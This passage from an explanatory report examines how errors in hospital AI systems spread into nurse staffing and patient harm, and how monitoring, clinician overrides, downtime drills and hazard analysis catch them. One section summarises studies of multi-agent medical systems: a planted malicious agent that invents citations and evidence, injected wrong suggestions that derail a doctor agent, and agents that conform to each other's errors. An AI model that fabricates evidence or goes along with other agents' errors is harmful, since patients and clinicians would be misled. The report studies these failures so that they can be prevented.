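g also changes with conditions, and this makes a ward fragile. A nurse with time to spare can absorb an extra hour of work, so g is close to zero on a quiet shift. On a busy one, almost any delay causes another. Suppose one absence leaves 2 hours of unmet need with g = 0.2, and two absences leave 4 hours with g = 0.5. The totals are 2.5 and 8 hours, so twice as many absences cause more than three times the harm.

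To estimate g directly, a hospital needs a brief, unplanned disturbance, such as a cardiac arrest that occupies two nurses for an hour. A nurse's absence is unsuitable because it continues into the next round. The analyst compares the hours after many such emergencies with the same hours on similar shifts without one. If the ward has 10 extra late observations in the first round and 25 in total by the time it returns to normal, the total is 2.5 times the initial error, so g = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6.

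That figure includes every way one delay leads to another, even a nurse just catching up on her round, so it doesn't isolate the software's contribution. To isolate it, the hospital would have to compare periods when the charge nurse followed the acuity score with periods when she didn't. A busy night can also inflate the estimate, because it makes every round worse without any feedback between them.

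The other method is to measure each link separately and multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one unmet hour causes two late sets of observations, one late set in 20 delays a warning, and each delayed warning hides 3 hours of need. Then g = 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3, and the total error is about 1.4 times the first error. If only one late set in 100 delays a warning, g is 0.06 and the feedback adds little. Most late observations belong to stable patients, so this chain may add few nursing hours on average. But a delayed warning could still kill a patient, so an analyst should count delayed warnings as well as hours. Late charting probably has a higher g, because it can distort the scores of all of a busy nurse's patients, whether or not they are deteriorating.

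Because g is a product of the links, halving any one link halves g. Reducing g from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the total from 5 to about 1.7. A hospital can therefore weaken whichever link is easiest to change, even if the error began at another.

### What stops the growth

In practice, an error stops growing when someone has time to spare or looks at the patient. A colleague may help, a nurse at handover may notice that the man is confused, or the charge nurse may ignore the score. Otherwise, the patient eventually becomes so ill that anyone can see it.

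In England, staff often use their own judgement to check staffing at the start of a shift. Of the country's 148 acute trusts, 91 answered a survey that Saville and colleagues cite. When reviewing whether a shift had enough nurses, 75% used professional judgement and 69% used a system that scores patients' needs. The survey doesn't show which one trusts follow when the two disagree, and judging that a ward needs another nurse helps only if one is available. The Southampton group found that moving staff between wards and hiring temporary staff can reduce understaffing, but only if the hospital employs enough nurses in the first place.

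Software can also stop an error from spreading. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, recommend checkpoints between components. For example, a planning agent should use a model's output only if it passes certain checks, such as a limit on the model's uncertainty. If the output fails, a person reviews it or a fallback takes over. The chapter presents this as a direction for research, without test results.

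An uncertainty limit might not catch the man with the infection, since a model can make a confident prediction from old data. Checking the age of his last observations would be more useful. When they are overdue, the screen could show his risk as "unknown" instead of "low", and the acuity software could then allow more nursing time, which would help counter the error. On a very busy evening, however, many patients would become "unknown" at once, and the ward would ask for nurses the hospital may not have.

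### Errors passing between AI agents

Some diagnostic systems use several AI agents that discuss a case, so an error can spread among them before it reaches a nurse or the patient record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. This differs from the blind spots that similar models share, because the agents may start with different answers and abandon the correct one during the discussion.

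*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one wrong suggestion could derail a simulated consultation. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns, could request tests, and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. The researchers found the turn at which the doctor agent's working diagnosis had changed most, and inserted a suggestion to consider a particular area of medicine at that point. Another agent wrote these suggestions, although the study calls them human interventions.

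In the main comparison, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy only from 50% to 48%. The effect was much larger in 25 cases where the diagnosis had been unstable with both the patient and the specialist. The doctor agent got 15 of these right (60%) without a suggestion and 8 (32%) when a wrong one arrived during the patient's turns. The sample is small, but it suggests that an average over all cases can hide a group in which the system is easily misled.

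Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 44% with one wrong suggestion to 36% with three. This result is hard to interpret because the study gives a baseline of 19% for that test, which would mean that one wrong suggestion more than doubled accuracy. The baseline for a different group of 21 cases is also 19%, so the figure may have been copied from there.

Wrong suggestions also led the doctor agent to request more tests. On a ward, those tests would take up nurses' time and raise the patient's acuity score, as in the second chain. Correct suggestions improved accuracy but made the agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist.

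How the agents are connected affects how far a bad contribution spreads. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of five GPT-4o agents with harmful medical requests, such as ones that encouraged the misuse of medicines. The researchers then replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations and evidence. Another AI system scored the safety of each group's response from 0 to 90, using the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

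| Arrangement | How the agents share information | Fall in safety score after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | All read and add to a common store | 9.6% |
| Layers | Each layer passes its work on, and the last one summarises | 4.5% |
| Centralised | A leader gives the verdict | 3.6% |
| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages without a leader | 2.7% |

With three rounds of discussion, the fall in the centralised group grew from 3.6% to 18.7%, while in the decentralised group it stayed at 2–3%. A leader may therefore limit the damage at first but become a weak point if the malicious agent has time to influence it. In the shared pool, the fall shrank from 13.4% with three agents to 8.4% with six.

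The test measured ethical safety under deliberate sabotage, so we can't use its percentages to predict how an accidental misdiagnosis would spread. Chen and colleagues scored the leader's verdict in the centralised group but the whole discussion in the shared pool and the decentralised group. The shared pool and the decentralised group can therefore be compared more fairly, and the difference between them is the largest. This comparison is relevant to hospitals because a patient record resembles a shared pool in that many systems and people read and add to it. A wrong entry from one agent could reach the acuity score, the early-warning score and every other agent that reads the record.

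*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied honest errors by running six multi-agent systems on medical exam questions and medical images. Two people read the 3,600 resulting discussions and classified what went wrong. In 5.9% of the failures, a correct minority gave way to a wrong majority, while 19.7% came from gaps in knowledge that all the agents shared, which discussion could not fix. In 68.6% of the successes, every agent was right from the start.

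An automated audit in the same study gives much higher rates of suppressed minorities, averaging 24% to 38% depending on the system, but these are probably too high. On the hardest set of questions, one system answered only 22% correctly, and the audit found a suppressed minority in 79% of its cases. The audit seems to have counted nearly every wrong answer as a suppressed minority, even when no agent was right. The 5.9% from human readers is more credible, though it is a share of failures, not of all cases.

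According to the audit, the agents also lost between 11% and 63% of the key facts in their first proposals by the time they reached a conclusion, depending on the system. Much of the loss happened when one agent summarised the others. With further rounds of discussion, the share of important disagreements that the conclusion ignored fell from 66% in the first round to 31% in the third, but the agents relied more on counting votes and less on the quality of the arguments. Gu and colleagues used a language model for the audit, so clinicians need to check the figures.

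If one of five agents flags possible sepsis and the summary leaves this out, nobody orders hourly observations and the first chain can begin. A hospital could prevent this by alerting the nurse whenever any agent flags a possible emergency. But if each agent raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, at least one of the five will do so for 41% of healthy patients, which would start the second chain. A less burdensome option is to keep the dissenting view in the summary, where the doctor can see it, and alert the nurse only when two or more agents agree. Under the same assumptions, this would cause false alerts for about 8% of healthy patients, but the nurse would get no alert when only one agent correctly flags an emergency.

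## Whether staff, monitoring and downtime plans catch the failures

Hospitals rely on three protections when their software is wrong. Clinicians can overrule it, monitoring can reveal that it has got worse, and staff can fall back on manual procedures. Clinicians' ability to overrule the software has the most research behind it, and the results are mixed.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

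Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Letting clinicians overrule the software does little to prevent omission errors, because when it misses a case of sepsis, there is nothing on the screen to overrule. Most experiments test commission errors.

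The best-known study is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
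|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The AI was simulated, so the figures can't be carried over to a real product.

Human advice can cause the same problem. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues ran an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't remove the effect.

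In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, worked through six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model on every case. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Part of that gap may reflect help from the extra correct advice, so the trial can't show that the second group did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice did push accuracy below the unaided level.

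*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a design that a hospital could copy. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctor was right at first and the model was wrong in 48 decisions, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

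Doctors who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned to see convincing sources, so those who were already unsure may have been readier both to accept the source and to switch. The doctors also had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which many hospital screens don't require, so the overall rate of 35% may understate how often doctors would switch in ordinary use.

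In a trial of *PulmoFoundation*, an AI for reading lung tissue, few correct diagnoses were lost to the AI's mistakes, mostly because the AI made few mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%) went from right to wrong because the reader adopted the AI's mistake. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and in 81 of these the reader's diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the reader had a correct diagnosis to lose, and 12 of 39 is 31%. The 0.2% figure therefore doesn't show that readers are good at resisting the AI's errors, and it would rise if the software got worse.

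Evidence from ordinary care is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who hadn't, and found no systematic difference. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison would probably miss a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

Clinicians can also reject correct advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A hospital that counts only how often staff overrule the software would reward them for ignoring it. It needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that staff reject and the share of correct outputs that they accept.

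### What it takes to overrule the software

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a hospital's AI system in Henderson, Nevada, flagged sepsis in an elderly woman who had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

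This is Hart's account, and the hospital wouldn't comment on the case. The alert may have been correct, since a dialysis patient can have sepsis. The danger came from the protocol that turned the alert into an order, so a better sepsis model might not have prevented it.

Hart needed enough knowledge to recognise what the catheter meant, and time to examine the patient before the fluids went in. He also needed someone with the authority to change the treatment, and the doctor happened to be within earshot. A nurse in Hart's position also needs protection from discipline, because refusing a charge nurse's instruction can look like defiance.

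An error gets through if staff lack the knowledge, authority, protection or time needed to catch it, and training can improve only their knowledge. Suppose staff have each of the first three for 95% of errors, and enough time for 93%. If these are independent, staff catch about 80% of errors (0.95³ × 0.93).

UCSF's tool lets the charge nurse accept or reject every assignment. But Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse, told WUSF that nurses push back a lot with Timpani and still consider the staffing unsafe. Such objections are probably common elsewhere. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports a union survey in which many nurses disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes.

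Some nurses' contracts now include AI safeguards. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year agreement covering about 1,500 staff. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that it includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, intended "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian had already negotiated AI safeguards in February (Fortune, 2026), although the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) called the Allegheny General terms a first.

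The union's published summary doesn't say who decides when a nurse and the software disagree, or whether a nurse who overrules it is safe from discipline. An analyst would have to read the clause itself to find out. The contract also raises staffing levels across the hospital's units, which could do as much as the AI clause to help nurses overrule the software, because it gives them time to do so.

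### A check that weakens when it is needed

Time is the first of the four to run out on a bad shift. If overload cuts the share of errors that staff have time to question from 93% to 58%, the catch rate falls from about 80% to about 50%, so about 50 of every 100 errors reach patients instead of about 20. A hospital that measured its catch rate on quiet days would still report about 80%.

Overloaded shifts may also produce more errors, for instance because charting runs late. Suppose a normal shift has 100 errors, of which staff miss 20, and an overloaded shift has 200, of which they miss 100. If one shift in five is overloaded, staff miss 80 errors over the four normal shifts and 100 on the overloaded one, so the overloaded shift accounts for more than half of the errors that reach patients.

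A hospital can measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors by planting errors in a simulation built from past cases. The clinician first decides without the software, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues, and then sees its output. The analyst counts only the planted errors in cases the clinician had first decided correctly. The hospital then needs to repeat the test with interruptions and twice as many patients, and compare the catch rates from the two runs. With 50 countable errors in each run, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 50% but not from 75%.

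Such a test will probably overstate how well staff catch errors. People look harder when they know that errors are coming, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong. If real software is wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test with 50 errors needs 2,500 cases, which a hospital could spread over several months of routine training. It could also run a simpler drill in which a nurse receives a dangerous order at three in the morning, and time how long she takes to reach someone who can cancel it.

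The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, says the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore has good reason not to assume that its staff will catch the AI's errors at the same rate as staff at another hospital.

### When the skill fades

Staff may also lose the knowledge they need to override an AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

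A drop of six points is large, and the doctors were experienced, but the study was observational. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, too. The result is best treated as a warning to be tested in a randomised study.

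No similar study exists for charge nurses who have stopped making assignments. A hospital about to install assignment software could run one cheaply by asking each charge nurse to make assignments by hand for the same imaginary shifts before the installation and again a year later.

### Noticing a decline

Drift monitoring means tracking a system's data and results over time to see whether it is getting worse. A hospital can track three kinds of measure, which differ mainly in how quickly they respond.

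| What to track | Examples | When a change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients without a recent blood count, delay between care and charting | Hours to days |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients, nursing hours requested per patient | Hours to days |
| Results | Share of sepsis cases flagged, late observations, understaffed shifts, deaths | Days to years |

Changes in inputs and outputs show up quickly, but their cause can be unclear. More sepsis alerts could mean a faulty update or a wave of infections. Standard thresholds can also miss changes that matter to nurses. A common measure is the population stability index, Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of patients who used to fall in score band i and qᵢ is the share now. Suppose 70% of patients used to have low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The index is about 0.05, which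 counts as stable under the usual rule of thumb (below 0.1), even though high scores, and therefore alerts, have risen by half.

Results are what the hospital cares about, but the rarer they are, the longer a decline takes to show. To detect a change in a rate from p₀ to p₁, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

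cases, if it knows the old rate well. The table applies this to a ward with 50 patients a month and a hospital with 1,000, where 5% of patients get sepsis.

| Decline | Cases needed | One ward | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged fall from 80% to 60% | 29 with sepsis | 12 months | 18 days |
| Sepsis cases flagged fall from 80% to 70% | 109 with sepsis | 3.6 years | 2 months |
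| Deaths rise from 4% to 4.36% | about 18,800 patients | 31 years | 19 months |

The last row applies the 9% increase in deaths from the Southampton study to every patient, for simplicity. No ward could detect that increase alone. A hospital should therefore pool data from its wards to track rare outcomes, and use late observations or understaffed shifts, which are far more frequent, as the early sign on each ward. But pooling can hide a severe fault on one ward.

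Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm risk has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. An alert that works can also be recorded as false, because a nurse who acts on it early may prevent the sepsis it predicted. A hospital can get around this by having clinicians review a random sample of alerts, and a random sample of patients without alerts to look for missed cases.

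Nurses' time is also worth tracking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That is only one nurse's estimate, and it would be a better rate than that of the sepsis models described earlier. But the hospital's policy requires staff to assess every alert in person, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

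### Who can switch it off

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on it. A hospital should name the person who can switch each system off, and a deputy for nights and weekends. It should also set the shutoff threshold in advance, because otherwise a committee that meets monthly will spend its first meeting debating whether the decline in performance is real. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital also has to check that it can stop the output without the vendor's help.

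UC Davis Health in California did drop a system called BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital began a trial on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients faster than the device flagged them. After about a year, the hospital decided against adopting BioButton because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Those monitors had stayed in use throughout, so the hospital could compare BioButton with them and give it up easily. But the decision came at the end of a pilot and doesn't show how fast a hospital could stop a system that suddenly became dangerous.

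An analyst can test how quickly staff respond to a failure by simulating a decline in acuity scores. She takes a copy of last year's data, lowers every score by 20% from a date that only she knows, and plays the data through the monitoring display day by day. She records when somebody notices, when that person reaches someone with the power to switch the system off, and when that second person makes a decision. She needs all three times because an alert on the first day is of little use if the decision takes another three weeks.

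### Working without the software

A downtime procedure is the manual way of working that hospital staff use when a computer system fails or someone deliberately switches it off. For it to work, staff must learn of the failure quickly, have the information they need on paper, and still know how to do the job without the system.

During the CrowdStrike outage, staff at ECU Health reported the first crashes at 1:30 in the morning, but the IT executive on call didn't hear of them until 3:40. The command centre for the whole hospital group opened at 5:30, and a group-wide email telling staff what to do went out at 8:20. Dennis and colleagues call the delay in alerting leaders a missed opportunity, and they note that the phones for reaching people after hours can have flat batteries or fail in the same outage. IT staff who worked closely with the wards helped by phoning every unit manager or charge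 nurse. A drill should therefore start at night, with staff having to raise the alarm without the usual phone system.

ECU Health still had its record system, but a cyberattack can be much worse. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures after a successful attack. With 12-hour shifts, the hospital would have to make about 48 nurse assignments per ward by hand, as well as the next roster.

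Published guidance on rehearsing nurse assignment by hand seems to be lacking, but a hospital can base a drill on the software's inputs. A charge nurse needs a list of patients with their beds, recent acuity scores, special needs and current nurses, and a list of the nurses on shift with their skills. The hospital can print both lists every few hours or save them on a computer that works without the network. The charge nurse starts the drill by finding the lists. If they are eight hours old, she also has to find out who has arrived since.

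She then makes the assignments while an observer times her. If she needs 40 minutes and the next shift starts in 30, the ward will begin the shift without a plan. An experienced colleague checks the result for skill mismatches and works out the heaviest actual workload given to any nurse. The first round can use an imaginary ward, but later rounds should use a real shift, with the software running out of her sight and the colleague ready to step in if an assignment is unsafe. Once that goes well, the hospital can add two absent nurses or a surge of admissions, because an outage can happen on a difficult shift.

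How often charge nurses practice making assignments by hand matters as much as how realistic the practice is. On a ward with 12 charge nurses, a monthly drill gives each nurse one turn a year, while making assignments by hand on one shift a week gives each about four. If the nurse writes down her own estimate of each patient's needs before she sees the acuity software's scores, the hospital also gets an independent check on the software.

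The drill should continue until the software is back in normal use. When a record system restarts, it lacks the orders and charting from the outage, so patients who needed the most care may have the lowest acuity scores. The ward should keep its handmade assignments until nurses have entered the missing records. The hospital may need extra staff to enter them, since the nurses who worked through the outage will be furthest behind.

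## Hazard analysis and safety cases in hospitals today

Before a system goes live, hospital safety teams try to list the ways it could cause harm, because a hospital can rehearse only for failures that somebody has thought of. Most of their methods come from engineering and work well for one system at a time, but they are weaker when two systems fail for the same reason or when one passes its error to the other.

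### From hazards to a safety case

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software that counts as a device. A manufacturer starts with the product's intended use and lists the hazards. It estimates each risk from how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it, preferably by changing the design. It also has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep collecting information after the product goes on sale.

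Suppose a manufacturer finds that its sepsis alert misses a third of cases. Retraining the model could lower that share. If the manufacturer only added a warning to the manual telling nurses to keep checking patients, the alert would still miss a third of cases, and the warning would help only if nurses read it and had time to do the checks.

England adds two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. NHS England says manufacturers that follow ISO 14971 must still meet DCB0129, which has extra obligations, such as appointing a clinical safety officer. This officer is a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use.

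The safety officer's main documents are the hazard log and the safety case. The hazard log is a running record of the ways the system could cause harm and the measures taken against each. An entry for acuity software might name the hazard (late charting makes a score too low), the harm (a patient gets too little nursing) and the control (the charge nurse checks the scores of new arrivals). The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For this entry, the evidence might be an audit of how many low scores charge nurses corrected on busy shifts, since without one there is no evidence that they notice the errors.

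The manufacturer and the hospital each have to assess the risks, because the manufacturer can't know how every ward works. The manufacturer might assume that nurses chart at the bedside, for example, when the night staff at one hospital write their notes on paper and type them up at six in the morning.

Many hospitals don't have hazard analyses or safety cases for the digital technologies they use. In early 2025, researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 178 supplied full or partial figures. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that about 70% of the 14,747 technologies in use had no documented safety assurance. The median organisation had fully assured about a quarter of its technologies. BMJ Group reports that only 17% of technologies across all organisations were fully assured. This is lower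 than the median, which suggests that organisations with more technologies had assured a smaller share of them. A technology without this documentation may still be safe, but others can't check the argument for its safety.

The two standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, before hospitals had language models. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups about revising them, and its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all the groups found gaps, including AI governance and complex interactions between systems. The public consultation announced in its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether the standards should cover integration with other companies' systems, and whether they should cover organisations' accountability for risks that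 can transfer across systems. Both questions are relevant to an error that starts in a sepsis alert and ends in a nurse's workload. NHS England has promised a report on the responses, but it does not seem to have been published yet, so the 2018 versions still apply.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

A common way to fill a hazard log is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It began in aerospace, and hospitals later adopted it for surgery and medicines, according to *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review paper that has not been peer-reviewed. A team lists how and why each part of a system could fail, and with what effect. It then scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures.

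Here are two rows with invented scores:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning score doesn't flag a deteriorating patient | Late charting | Treatment starts late | His nurse notices that he looks ill | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Acuity score is too low | Late charting | His nurse gets an extra patient | Charge nurse corrects the score | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |

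If the hospital acts on any product above 200, it will do nothing about either failure. (The product is a crude measure anyway. A failure with a severity of 3 that happens constantly can also score 180, so a team should review every very severe failure whatever its product.)

Each row is reasonable by itself, but late charting appears in both, and a team that scores one row at a time has no reason to compare the causes. When charting falls behind, the two failures happen together, and the nurse who is supposed to notice that the patient looks ill has just been given an extra patient. If that raises the difficulty of detecting a missed deterioration from 5 to 8, the product becomes 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. A low acuity score that helps hide a dying patient deserves a severity of 9, which makes its product 9 × 6 × 5 = 270. Both failures now need action, although neither piece of software has changed.

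The rows also don't show how one failure can cause the other. A missed illness leads to no new orders, which keeps the acuity score low. A team could add "missed illness" as a cause of the low acuity score, but it probably will only if people who know the diagnostic software and people who know the staffing software fill in the table together.

Newer versions of FMEA for AI help only partly. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* sorts failures into seven categories: reasoning, hallucination, misuse of tools, memory, automation bias, attacks or unfamiliar data, and unfairness between groups. This is a useful checklist for a single agent, but no category covers two systems failing together. Pan and colleagues use four levels, from technical components up to networks and governance, and put dependence between agents in the top level. A team using their version would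 at least have to consider whether its systems share a weakness.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the whole ward instead of its parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it with colleagues because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, if the instructions passing between them are unsafe. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar approach to AI agents. Safety engineers already expect people to make errors and design the surroundings to limit the damage, and Bellay and colleagues want them to treat agents the same way. For instance, they propose that before an agent carries out any of its planned actions, it should work out what would happen if one of them failed. They don't test these proposals.

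In the first of STPA's four steps, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a death from a treatable illness, and the hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody is watching.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. On this ward, the acuity software advises the charge nurse, who assigns patients to nurses. The early-warning score prompts a nurse to call a doctor. Both programs get their patient information from nurses' charting.

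In the third step, the team asks how each instruction could be unsafe:

| How it could be unsafe | "Call a doctor" | "Give this nurse another patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The patient is deteriorating and no alert appears | A nurse with time to spare gets nobody, so a colleague is overloaded |
| Given when it shouldn't be | A false alert takes the nurse away from sicker patients | The nurse already has a deteriorating patient |
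| Too early or too late | The alert comes after the patient has collapsed | The software uses scores from before the patient's operation |
| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The alert clears after one normal reading | The nurse keeps the extra patient after the score has been corrected |

The fourth step looks for causes, including missing or outdated information. For example, if a deteriorating patient's last recorded observations were normal and nobody has charted since, that could cause both the missing alert and the assignment of an extra patient to that patient's nurse. On the diagram, the arrows to both programs start at the nurse's charting. The diagram also shows a loop, because an extra patient leaves the nurse less time to chart.

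The team can turn this into a safety requirement that neither program may treat a patient's observations as current once new ones are overdue. To test this, the team can stop charting for one patient in a copy of the system and check whether both screens change.

STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap by scoring each failure path. The score is the product of factors such as frequency and severity, divided by K. K is the chance of catastrophe without safety controls divided by the chance with them, so a control that cuts the chance from 10% to 2% has a K of 5. Basing K on probabilities is better than asking a committee to rate a control out of ten. But the final scores aren't in units of harm, and the paper demonstrates the method only in simulations of a warehouse robot and a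 banking agent. An older method is easier for a hospital to interpret.

### A fault tree with a shared cause

A fault tree works backwards from one bad event through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Let T be the event that a deteriorating patient gets no alert *and* his nurse is too overloaded to notice. Late charting (C) can cause both halves. The alert can also fail for a reason of its own (A), such as a badly chosen threshold, and the nurse can be overloaded because of an unrelated error in the acuity score (B). So

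T = (C or A) and (C or B) = C or (A and B).

The expression simplifies because late charting is enough to satisfy both brackets. What looked like two layers of protection is only one layer whenever charting is late. If A, B and C are independent, with probabilities a, b and c, then

P(T) = c + (1 − c)ab.

Suppose charting is late on 2% of shifts and A and B each have a 5% chance of occurring. Each half of T then has a probability of 6.9%. Multiplying these two probabilities, which assumes the halves are independent, gives about 0.5% for T, but the formula gives 2.2%.

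The team can also add the path between the systems. Suppose that when the alert fails on its own, the missing orders lower the acuity score enough to overload the nurse 30% of the time. The ab in the formula becomes a × [b + (1 − b) × 0.3], because the missing orders can now also cause the overload.

| What the calculation includes | Chance of T |
|---|---|
| Two failure rates, multiplied | 0.5% |
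| Late charting as a shared cause | 2.2% |
| Late charting, plus the path from missed illness to low acuity score | 3.6% |

The tree also shows how much a repair would help. A new sepsis model that halved the alert's own faults would reduce the 3.6% only to 2.8%, because late charting would still disable the alert.

A fault tree has no loops, so it can't represent an error that passes round the ward several times. It also contains only the causes that the team puts in, so a team that hasn't noticed the shared charting will draw two separate branches and get 0.5%. It makes sense to do STPA first and then draw a fault tree for the worst scenarios it finds.

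### AMLAS and the AI Clinician

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) to guide developers in showing that a machine-learning model meets a safety requirement, which none of these methods covers. AMLAS links each hazard in the wider system to requirements for the model and requires evidence at six stages: the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

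For example, the hazard of a missed deterioration might lead to a requirement that the model flag 80% of sepsis cases among patients without a recent blood count. The developers would have to show that the training data included enough such patients and that the model reached 80% on patients it hadn't trained on. The hospital would then keep measuring the rate on its own wards. If the rate fell to 60%, the hospital and the developers would know which part of the safety argument had failed.

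The most complete published example concerns the AI Clinician, a research system that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned by reinforcement learning from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and for each block it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

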